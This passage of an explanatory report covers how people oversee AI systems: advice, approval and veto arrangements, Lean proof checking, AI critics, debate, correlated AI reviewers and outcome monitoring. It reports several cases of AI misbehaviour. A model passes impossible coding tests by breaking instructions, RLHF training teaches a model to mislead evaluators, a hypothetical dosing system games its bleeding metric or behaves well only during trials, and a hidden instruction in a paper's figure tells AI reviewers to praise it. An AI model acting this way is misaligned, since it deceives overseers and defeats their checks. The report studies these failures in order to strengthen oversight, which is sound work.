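### Recommendations aimed at people's mistakes

Designers can also leave every decision to a person but focus the AI's advice on the cases people get wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested this in a game where 1,083 people each decided which of 25 imaginary applicants to hire. Players knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had data only on the applicant's personality type. All the engineering applicants were good hires, as were 60% of those in sales and 40% of those in communications. Either piece of information alone, used perfectly, would give the right decision 76% of the time.

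| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Best prediction for all applicants | 76.2% |
| Best prediction for sales and communications applicants only | 81.6% |

The most successful algorithm left engineers out of its calculations because players could judge them without help. As a result, it advised against one personality type that the ordinary algorithm recommended hiring. That advice was wrong for engineers but useful for other candidates. Players deviated from this algorithm more often than from the ordinary one (25.6% of the time, compared with 19.7%) and made better decisions with it. Its recommendations could not have beaten the ordinary algorithm's if both had been applied automatically.

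Two other versions also gave no advice for some personality types, leaving players to decide alone. They reached 78.8% and 80.1%. With one of them, a perfectly rational player could in theory have got 24 of the 25 decisions right, so simpler advice may be easier to use well.

The game made this unusually easy because the designers knew exactly what the players knew. A real employer would need records of where its staff go wrong without AI, and would have to collect them before introducing the system or have staff make some decisions without advice. It would also be dangerous to let this kind of advice take effect unless a reviewer vetoed it, because the algorithm would reject good engineers by default and an inattentive reviewer would not stop it.

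### What happens as the AI improves

Some evidence suggests that *c* falls as AI gets better. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that errors become easier to miss as they become rarer, and cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as accuracy rises. In an experiment described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), recruiters with a better AI read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. The remaining errors are probably also harder to recognise, since developers tend to fix obvious ones first, but that is an inference.

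The wrong override rate should fall too, because people follow a more accurate system more often, as in Loconte and colleagues' experiment. But it has to fall a long way for overrides to do more good than harm. If *cr* stays at 0.4 and all errors are equally harmful, *f* must be below 1.2% when the AI is right 97% of the time and below 0.4% when it is right 99% of the time. If *c* also halves, so do those limits.

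Any account of how this differs between advice and veto is mostly inference, because no experiment has varied both the arrangement and the AI's accuracy on a large enough scale. Under advice, a clinician has to write every order anyway, so substituting a preferred dose takes little extra effort and *f* may stay high. Under veto, only objecting takes effort, so both *c* and *f* probably fall faster.

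The default outcome adds a difference that follows from the arithmetic. Suppose the reviewer's response rate *p* is the same for right and wrong outputs. If *c* and *f* now apply only to the cases that get a response, accuracy under veto is

*a* + *p*[(1 − *a*)*cr* − *af*]

Under advice or approval nothing happens in the other cases, so the share of patients who get the right dose is

*p*[*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*cr*]

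If the AI is right 97% of the time and the clinician from the table responds 90% of the time, the result is 93.7% under veto and 84.0% under advice. As the AI's accuracy, *a*, rises, a larger share of the doses held up by an absent clinician are ones the patient needed.

But if a clinician with veto power responds to only half the doses, accuracy rises from 93.7% to 95.2%, because the clinician has fewer chances to overrule a correct dose. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would think its supervision was improving, even though the clinician was letting through more of the rare doses that could kill someone.

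## Checks that do not need a more capable reviewer

Reviewers can catch errors in work they could not have done themselves if checking is easier than doing, if another system points out the flaw, or if the consequences appear in time. For example, a clinician who would have chosen a worse dose than the AI can still notice that the patient is allergic to the drug. Some of these checks work equally well whether the AI is misaligned or mistaken, but others fail once the AI tries to pass them.

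### Proofs that a computer can check

Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying 83 by 97. A mathematical proof that took years to find can often be checked in far less time, though a long one may still take a specialist months.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. It is unclear whether someone at OpenAI or an outside mathematician spotted the error, so we can't tell from this case which kind of review worked. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, and the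 Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch to expect more errors.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts did, according to Xena's mathematics blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

A Lean user writes a theorem's definitions and statement in Lean's programming language, followed by a proof that spells out every logical step. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. If a sign error makes a step invalid, the kernel rejects the proof. It applies the same rules whether the proof came from a professor or from a model that would mislead a reviewer to get its work accepted.

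Writing proofs in this form used to be too slow for most research. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof was 13 million lines, too long for anyone to read. The mathematician who writes the Xena blog ran out of memory while running the check and had to borrow a 96-core machine from Anthropic.

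A proof checker suits both advice and veto because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. A mathematician can use it to find out whether an advising AI's proof is safe to build on. It can also act as a hard limit that stops an AI under veto from publishing a theorem whose proof fails.

### Whether it is the right theorem

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but not that the statement is what the mathematician meant. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the two-line version is false.

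Lean would at least reject any proof of that version. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because its proof will pass. For instance, if a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a mistranslation produces a true theorem about something else, with no error message.

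For about 38 (13%) of the 290 theorems with Lean code, OpenAI's code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper reports a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main statement in its Lean code is only a corollary. A reader who saw that the paper came with checked code could easily assume that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

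Some statements are much easier to check than others. OpenAI's result on the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed, has a nine-line statement that uses the standard library's definition of the function. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, say this leaves little room for rigging. The company Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena knows of nobody who claims to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof works, since a careless mistake would probably have made the theorem false. This is good evidence against accidental errors, but it is weaker when a system is free to choose its definitions and is rewarded for finishing the proof.

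Proof checking can also fail. A Lean command called "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and everything built on it remains unproved. noze found no uses of "sorry" in the main files of the ten results it examined. In August 2026, Lean's developers described a soundness bug in its kernel, a fault that could let it accept a false theorem. A mistaken model would exploit such a bug only by chance, but a model trained to get proofs accepted might learn to look for one. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, notes that users can export proofs and check them independently, so a false proof would have to pass two programs with different faults.

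The safest procedure is for a person to finalize the statement before the AI starts work. The reviewer then approves the question, which a specialist can often understand, instead of the answer.

### Easy checks that are incomplete or that nobody makes

Few tasks can be stated as exactly as a theorem. Programmers usually check software by running it on examples with known answers, which shows only that it works on those examples. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed programming tests to contradict the written instructions, so that a model could pass only by breaking the instructions. In one version, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of these impossible tasks. Tests written to catch honest mistakes can therefore give false reassurance about a model that treats passing as the goal. Hiding some tests from the model helps, because it can't tailor its program to examples it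 hasn't seen.

Looking up whether a cited paper exists takes about a minute, but the check only helps if someone makes it. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an analysis of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. One in 277 papers from early 2026 cited a paper that did not exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. The increase coincided with the spread of AI writing tools. Software can check that cited papers exist before submission, so this check should be built into the system rather than left to a reviewer.

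### AI critics

An AI critic examines another system's work and points out possible flaws, so the reviewer can judge a specific objection instead of searching the whole output. If the critic notes that a sign changes without reason on page 31 of a 60-page manuscript, a mathematician can check that in a few minutes instead of reading for weeks. The critic doesn't have to be trustworthy, as long as the reviewer can tell whether the objection is right.

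In an early experiment, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a critic model on programs into which people had inserted errors. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the critic's comments to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones, so the human reviewer's main contribution was to reject false alarms.

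How much work it takes to check a critic's objections depends on how rare errors are. Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong, and a critic flags 80% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones (invented figures). Out of 1,000 outputs, it would correctly flag 16 and wrongly flag 98, so only about one objection in seven would be right. If reviewers got used to rejecting objections, they would soon ignore the critic, as clinicians ignore medication alerts. If they accepted every objection, they would spoil up to 98 good outputs to fix 16 bad ones.

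A critic's usefulness also depends on what it shows the reviewer. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people check factual claims with an AI assistant. People relied too much on the assistant when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only the evidence it had found. A critic for the dosing system should therefore display the kidney result that conflicts with the dose, and perhaps leave out its opinion that the dose is wrong.

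Critics work well for advice and approval, where the reviewer has time to examine an objection. Under veto, a critic is useful if its objection pauses the action. If the countdown continues, the clinician may have to assess an unfamiliar argument in the last minute before the order goes out.

### Debate between models

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person chooses between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that defending a lie would be harder than exposing one, so that a judge could correctly decide a question too difficult to answer alone.

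Early results on debate conflicted. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer difficult questions about stories. Michael and colleagues (2023) had better results with longer debates between people who had read a story. Judges who could not see the full story were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from only one adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. With AI debaters, Khan and colleagues (2024) reported 88% accuracy among human judges, compared with 60% for people who had no help. In both the 2023 and 2024 experiments, software marked quotations that really came from the story, so judges had some facts they could trust without trusting either debater, which is not always possible at work.

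More recently, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which they already had opinions. Some discussed each claim with a single AI adviser assigned to one side, and others heard two advisers argue opposite sides. Debate improved accuracy by 4–10% over the single adviser. On the COVID-19 claims, it improved accuracy by up to 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs and by 4.7% for sceptics.

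Human judges in that experiment had an overall accuracy of about 70%, which doesn't show what share of errors they caught. False alarms are a particular concern because one debater has to attack every answer, including the right ones. A hospital that held a debate over every dose would give its clinicians a persuasive case against thousands of correct doses a year. It makes more sense to reserve debate for decisions that are already in doubt.

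The comparison with a single adviser also makes debate look better than it would in an ordinary workplace. An adviser assigned a side at random argues for the wrong answer half the time, whereas a good AI system is usually right. To test whether debate improves on normal advice, researchers would have to let the single adviser recommend the answer it considers best.

Debate is meant to work even if one model is trying to mislead the judge, but a dishonest debater can build a long argument with a flaw buried in it. The opponent may be sure that the conclusion is wrong without being able to find the bad step, so the judge has to weigh a detailed case against a vague objection. Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed rules under which an honest debater can win without finding the flaw, but their proof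 assumes that the argument doesn't depend on tiny differences in the probabilities of its steps.

Training a model on human judgements can also make its errors harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues rewarded a model when people approved of its answers, then gave new evaluators a few minutes to check each one. After this training, the evaluators mistook wrong answers for right ones 24 percentage points more often on reading questions and 18 points more often on programming tasks. The model had not improved at either task. It had learned what people approve of, as the misaligned dosing system does, without being told to deceive anyone.

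Debate takes too long for most actions under a short veto window. It works better for advice and approval, especially when there are only a few high-stakes decisions and a judge can spend half an hour on each.

### A second AI with the same blind spots

A second AI can also replace the human reviewer entirely, as in the experiment where a classifier outperformed human testers at stopping dangerous commands. It is fast enough to check every action, so it can be used whether actions need approval or go ahead unless vetoed. It will catch fewer errors if it makes the same mistakes as the first model.

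Suppose each model gets a share *m* of cases wrong, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, where 0 means that the errors are independent and 1 that they always coincide. The second model then catches this share of the first model's errors:

catch rate = (1 − *m*)(1 − *ρ*)

| Errors per model | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 45% |
| 1% | 99% | 49.5% |

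With a correlation *ρ* of 0.5, making both models ten times as accurate hardly changes the share of errors the reviewer catches. That share can't rise above 1 − *ρ*, however accurate the models get. They make fewer errors, but the reviewer still misses about half of them.

Real models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice results, when two models were both wrong, they had chosen the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, and the three wrong ones equally likely to be chosen, two wrong answers would match by chance only a third of the time. An alarm that sounds whenever two models disagree would therefore miss 60% of the cases in which both are wrong.

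The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a value of *ρ*. To estimate *ρ* for its own systems, a hospital would need to run both models on cases with known answers and count how often they failed together.

Buying the second model from another company is only a partial remedy. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer made more similar errors, but that the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

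Giving the reviewing model different information may help more than choosing one from a different developer. If both models read the same wrong weight in the patient's record, they will agree on the wrong dose. A reviewer that reads the scale directly could catch the error even if it is an identical copy of the first model.

A correlation measured on ordinary mistakes won't reveal the problems that misalignment adds. Two models with the same training may share an unwanted goal as well as a gap in their knowledge, and a model can tailor its writing to win an AI reviewer's approval, as some people already do. Retraction Watch reports that a publisher retracted a paper after a sleuth found a hidden instruction for any AI reviewer to give it a good review. The instruction was inside a figure, in tiny text the same colour as the graph, so a human reader would probably have seen only the graph.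 Claude Code's classifier has some protection against this kind of manipulation because it never sees the agent's explanations.

### Waiting to see what happens

Even when nobody can judge an action in advance, people can sometimes judge its result. A clinician may not know whether 5 milligrams of the blood thinner warfarin is right for a patient, but a blood test within days will show whether the blood is clotting too slowly. Apixaban, another blood thinner, has no routine test of this kind, so a wrong dose may go unnoticed until the patient bleeds or has a stroke.

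The delay determines how many people are harmed before anyone can stop the system. Suppose it handles *n* patients a day, a new fault harms a share *e* of them, and each harm becomes visible after *D* days. If the hospital stops the system after seeing *k* cases, the number harmed is roughly

*k* + *neD*

Suppose a system treats 100 patients a day, a fault harms 2% of them, and the alarm threshold is five cases. A three-day delay then means about 11 patients harmed, and a 30-day delay means about 65, because by the time the first five cases trigger the alarm, the others have already received the wrong dose.

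A trial run reduces the second part of the formula. If the hospital used the new system for only ten patients a day, a 30-day delay would mean about 11 patients harmed instead of 65. But the trial would take about 55 days to expose the fault instead of 32, and the other patients would have to wait for any benefit from the system.

The formula works only if staff can recognise each harm as the system's fault. Some patients bleed even on the right dose, so the hospital needs a comparison group. Detecting an increase in serious bleeding from 2% to 3% would take about 3,800 patients in each group, by the sample-size formula from the section on measurement. Outcome monitoring is therefore good at finding frequent faults but poor at finding rare ones, unless a single case is strange enough to prompt an investigation.

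Errors can be slow to surface even when the evidence is public. In May 2026 the editors of an education journal published an editorial in which at least nine of the 31 references were fake or had the wrong journal or author names. The publisher retracted it on 12 November, six months later.

Undoing a step also requires knowing what depends on it. OpenAI could withdraw a manuscript in minutes, but it had to withdraw two more that relied on the same construction. Another manuscript in the release, a 62-page proof on whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other new results released with it. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues described both results as unconfirmed. If either one fails, the proof loses its support, even if every line of its own is correct.

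Reversible steps and trial runs are especially useful when the AI acts under human veto, because they limit the damage from an action that nobody stopped. They also work when the AI only advises, but then the outcome depends on the clinician's decision as well as the AI's advice. A good result might mean that the advice was right or that the clinician ignored it, so the hospital has to record both the recommended dose and the dose the patient received.

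A misaligned system can defeat this kind of monitoring by behaving well while the trial lasts, or by influencing what gets measured. If developers rewarded the dosing system for a low rate of recorded bleeding, it could learn to recommend fewer follow-up tests, so less bleeding would be recorded even as patients got worse. The measure should therefore come from a source the AI can't affect, such as tests on a schedule set by the hospital. Even then, no trial protects against a single catastrophic and irreversible action, because the harm is done by the time anyone sees the result.

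## Choosing an arrangement and testing it

An organisation choosing between advice, approval and veto can work through these steps in order:

1. Describe the decision: what the AI does, who reviews it, and what the reviewer can see and stop.
2. Estimate how often the AI is wrong, what a wrong action costs, and what it costs to delay or reject a right one.
3. Ask whether the reviewer has information the AI lacks and enough time to use it.
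4. Choose what happens to items that nobody attends to.
5. Set hard limits on losses that are too large to leave to a reviewer's attention.
6. Seed errors in the reviewer's ordinary work to measure the catch rate and the wrong override rate.
7. Before seeing the results, write down which result would change the arrangement.

Gaube and colleagues provide a template for the first step. It covers the task, the AI system, the people and the organisation, and then the people and tools that oversee them. When they filled it in for a hiring system, they noticed that two people shared oversight, so each might leave it to the other.

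The error rate should come from specialists who check a random sample of the AI's outputs, including ones nobody questioned.

A reviewer has separate information if they can see something the AI did not use, such as the patient or a signed contract. Dividing the review time by the number of items shows whether they have enough time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), specialists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. A reviewer in that position needs fewer items or more time, whichever arrangement the organisation chooses.

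### The default for items nobody attends to

Under approval, an item that nobody attends to waits, at an average cost of *D*. Under veto, it goes ahead. If the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases and a wrong action loses *L* on average, the expected cost of letting it go ahead is *eL*. Veto is therefore the cheaper default when

*e* < *D* / *L*

Suppose an AI agent pays a company's suppliers. A wrong payment costs the company $50,000 on average, and a payment that waits for a clerk costs $200 in late fees and lost discounts (all figures in this example are invented).

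| AI's error rate | Cost of waiting | Expected cost of going ahead | Better default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $200 | $500 | Approval |
| 0.4% | $200 | $200 | Equal |
| 0.2% | $200 | $100 | Veto |

The number of unattended payments affects how much the choice matters, but not which default is better. If the clerk misses 100 payments a month, the worse default costs an extra $30,000 a month at a 1% error rate and $10,000 at 0.2%. Delaying a wrong payment costs nothing, so the exact break-even error rate is *D* / (*D* + *L*), or 0.398%.

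The error rate in this formula has to be the rate for payments that nobody looks at. If most of those arrive on Friday evenings and fraudsters know it, the rate could be far above the average. *L* depends on how much the company can get back. If its bank recovers half the money, *L* falls to $25,000 and the break-even point doubles to 0.8%.

Hard limits can reverse the choice between advice and veto. If a $10,000 limit on each payment cuts the average loss to $5,000, the break-even point rises to 4%, and veto becomes the better default even at a 1% error rate. A person would then have to make the larger payments, with the AI only advising. A limit is also the right protection against a loss that would bankrupt the company, because a small chance of ruin can look acceptable in an average cost.

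The comparison assumes that under approval an unattended payment really does wait. Suppose the clerk approves a share *u* of these payments without reading them. They go through exactly as they would under veto, so the average saving from choosing approval shrinks to

(1 − *u*)(*eL* − *D*)

At a 1% error rate, requiring approval saves $300 per unattended payment if the clerk leaves them all waiting, $30 if the clerk approves 90% of them unread, and nothing if the clerk approves them all unread. In the last case, a company would gain more from a hard limit or an automatic check than from arguing about the default.

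This formula can't distinguish advice from approval, because nothing happens under either one until a person acts. Advice makes more sense where people need to stay in practice at the task or have to change most of the AI's outputs. Otherwise, approval makes more sense because it saves them the work of carrying out the action.

### Raising the catch rate

Training can include deliberate failures of the aid. Manzey and colleagues report that in two 2008 studies of the space capsule task (Bahner, Hueper and Manzey; Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey), people who had never seen the aid fail, for example during training, were more likely to accept its diagnoses without checking them. In Manzey's later experiment, an early failure cut the share of students who followed a wrong diagnosis from 20% to 5%.

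The failures in training probably need to resemble the errors the organisation fears. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey let some of their 24 participants experience faults that the aid missed, and only told the others that failures might occur. Those who had experienced the missed faults made fewer omission errors but no fewer commission errors, although such a small experiment could have failed to detect a modest effect.

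The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. This is consistent with the experiments if it means that training can't eliminate the bias, since some students still followed the wrong diagnosis after seeing the aid fail. Training takes time, and an organisation should also check whether it makes reviewers reject more of the AI's correct outputs.

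Software can also make people decide before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 online workers, who replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In some versions, people saw its suggestion immediately. In three others, they had to choose an ingredient, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing it. These three versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that choosing first works better than waiting.

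When the AI was wrong, people followed its suggestion in 64% of answers if they saw it immediately, compared with 48% in the other three versions. The share of correct answers was 8% with immediate suggestions and 27% in the other versions. People with no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so even people using the better versions did much worse on these questions than people without AI.

Accuracy across all questions was almost the same, at 56% with immediate suggestions and 57% with the other versions, so people must have done worse with the other versions when the AI was right. Because three-quarters of the AI's suggestions were correct, the averages imply that accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to 67%. This five-point loss is a rough estimate and could be due to chance. If it is real, and an AI is wrong only 1% of the time, an uncaught error would have to do about 26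 times as much harm as a wrong override for the measure to be worthwhile.

People also rated these versions as more complex. Judging first didn't help the physicians who classified heart sounds either, so an organisation should test this measure on its own reviewers before relying on it.

The evidence is better for asking people to write down their reasons. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) describes a randomised experiment with 129 students who had each drafted a research proposal. A language model gave each student eight suggestions, four of them deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion cited an invented theory with fictitious references. All the students accepted or rejected each suggestion, and half also had to give a brief reason each time.

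| | No reasons | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions rejected (catch rate) | 35% | 59% |
| Sound suggestions rejected (wrong override rate) | 19% | 14% |

The difference in wrong overrides was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that the extra catches came from general suspicion. Sensitivity, measured as *d′* in signal detection theory, rose from about 0.5 to 1.3.

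Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, the median time for all eight was 297 seconds with written reasons and 121 seconds without, a difference of 22 seconds per suggestion. That is little extra time when half the suggestions are flawed. If only one output in 100 were wrong and the gain in catch rate stayed the same, each extra catch would take about two and a half hours, so it makes sense to require reasons only for the riskiest items.

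The reasons were often shallow. Students accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding", or repeated the AI's claims about the benefits. Some gave the same reason for every rejection. An auditor therefore can't treat a written reason as proof that the reviewer understood the problem.

Another measure is to ask for fewer but larger approvals. A payments clerk with ten minutes can spend six seconds on each of 100 payments, or 30 seconds on each of the 20 largest. The clerk could also approve a new supplier and its bank account once, then let routine payments to that account go through.

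The evidence for this is indirect. Users of Claude Code reject whole plans much more often than single commands, but the rejection rate doesn't measure how many errors they catch. Tao and colleagues let a third group of students accept all eight suggestions with one choice, and 32% did. Among students who had to decide on each suggestion separately without giving reasons, 31% accepted all eight. Splitting a decision into many small ones may therefore add clicks but little scrutiny. However, fewer prompts did not make people noticeably more selective in Yan's experiment.

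Requiring fewer approvals also leaves more actions unreviewed, and one careless approval of a large bundle can let several errors through. In the payments example, the 80 small payments would need a hard limit on their daily total.

### A hospital image reader

The following case takes a hospital from its first estimates to a decision. All the figures are invented.

An AI drafts reports on chest X-rays for a radiologist to review. The radiologist has two minutes for each report and can open the patient's earlier X-rays, which the AI does not use. Specialists reread 2,000 X-rays and find that the AI missed an abnormality in 20 (1%) and reported one that wasn't there in 40 (2%).

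The hospital counts a needless follow-up scan as 1 unit of harm, a missed abnormality as 40, and a report that waits overnight as 0.2. A false finding leads to a needless scan, and so does a wrong override, which in this example always means a radiologist adding a finding to a correct report.

If a report goes out without anyone reading it, the expected harm is

0.01 × 40 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.42

This is more than the 0.2 from waiting, so the hospital chooses approval. It also bars the software from sending a report on any image that fails an automatic quality check.

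The hospital then tests two versions of approval. In one, the radiologist sees the AI's draft immediately, and in the other, only after recording a finding. Over several months, the hospital adds 400 old X-rays to the ordinary queue. Each has a confirmed diagnosis and a deliberately wrong draft. Half of the drafts miss an abnormality and half report one that isn't there. The software assigns each X-ray to a version at random and keeps reports on the old X-rays from reaching any treating doctor.

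Before the test, the hospital writes down how it will choose between the versions. If radiologists using the faster version catch at least half of the missed abnormalities, the hospital will use that version. Otherwise, it will use the slower version if that one meets the same threshold. If both fail, radiologists will go back to reading X-rays without the AI while the hospital looks for another solution.

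| | Draft shown immediately | Radiologist records a finding first |
|---|---|---|
| Missed abnormalities caught | 35 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| False findings caught | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Correct reports wrongly changed | 1% | 2% |
| Extra time per X-ray | None | 40 seconds |

The faster version clearly fails, since the 95% confidence interval for its 35% catch rate runs from 26% to 45%. The slower one passes, though the lower end of its interval is only about 50%. Averaging over both kinds of error would have given the faster version a catch rate of 57.5% and hidden its weakness.

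For every 1,000 X-rays, the slower version catches 2.5 more missed abnormalities, which prevents 100 units of harm. It also causes about ten more wrong overrides, which add ten units, and takes 11 hours of radiologists' time. The hospital decides to adopt it if it can find those hours. Otherwise, the queue would grow and more reports would wait overnight.

The hospital also writes down when it would reconsider veto. If false findings stay at 2%, the expected harm from an unread report falls to 0.2 when the AI misses an abnormality in 0.45% of X-rays. Below that rate, sending unread reports would do less harm than holding them. If the hospital reread about 670 X-rays that a new version of the AI had read and found no missed abnormality, that would be reasonable evidence that the new version had reached the 0.45% rate. The hospital would still need to repeat the seeded test under veto, because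 radiologists might check less carefully when reports can go out without their approval.

### Signs that a check has stopped working

A very high approval rate is a warning sign when reviewers reject less often than the AI is wrong. Even if every rejection is correct, the share of errors they catch can't exceed their rejection rate divided by the AI's error rate. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases and reviewers reject 0.1%, they catch at most 10% of its errors.

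Very short review times are another warning sign. In Tao's experiment, students who accepted everything without having to give reasons took a median of 53 seconds, less than half as long as the others. An organisation can time a careful colleague on a sample of items and look for approvals that are much faster. For example, someone who approves a two-page report in three seconds can't have read it. As with medication alerts, the organisation can also check whether complicated items take longer than simple ones.

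The clearest sign is that a reviewer catches no seeded errors. A reviewer who normally catches half of them has a 25% chance of missing two in a row but only a 3% chance of missing five, so five straight misses are a good reason to act.

The organisation should decide in advance what to do when one of these signs appears, such as lowering the hard limits or sending the reviewer fewer items. Replacing the reviewer may not help if the new one has the same productivity target. Gaube and colleagues warn that such targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

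### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's current text, will require that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both.

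The people overseeing the system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stay aware of automation bias. Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, because the students in the capsule experiment knew the aid could be wrong and many still followed its mistake.

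The article sets no minimum catch rate. It requires two people to confirm a biometric identification, but otherwise doesn't specify whether a system should advise, wait for approval or act under veto. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines, so an organisation can't avoid the high-risk rules by adding a reviewer.

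These requirements do not apply yet. Under the amended *Article 113*, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III. According to the National Law Review, these include employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, they take effect on 2 August 2028. This later date would usually apply to a hospital's image reader.

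The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The act presumes that a system complies if it conforms to an official standard, but by that October only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. A draft on human oversight is further behind. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's edition of the draft, has clauses on reaction times, on cases where people can't intervene in real time, and on testing for automation bias. Public consultation on it ended on 7 October 2026.

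It is therefore still unclear how much evidence regulators will want. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the hospital's radiologists have a button to reject the AI's draft, but the hospital would need a seeded test to discover that radiologists who see the draft first let through 65% of the abnormalities it misses.
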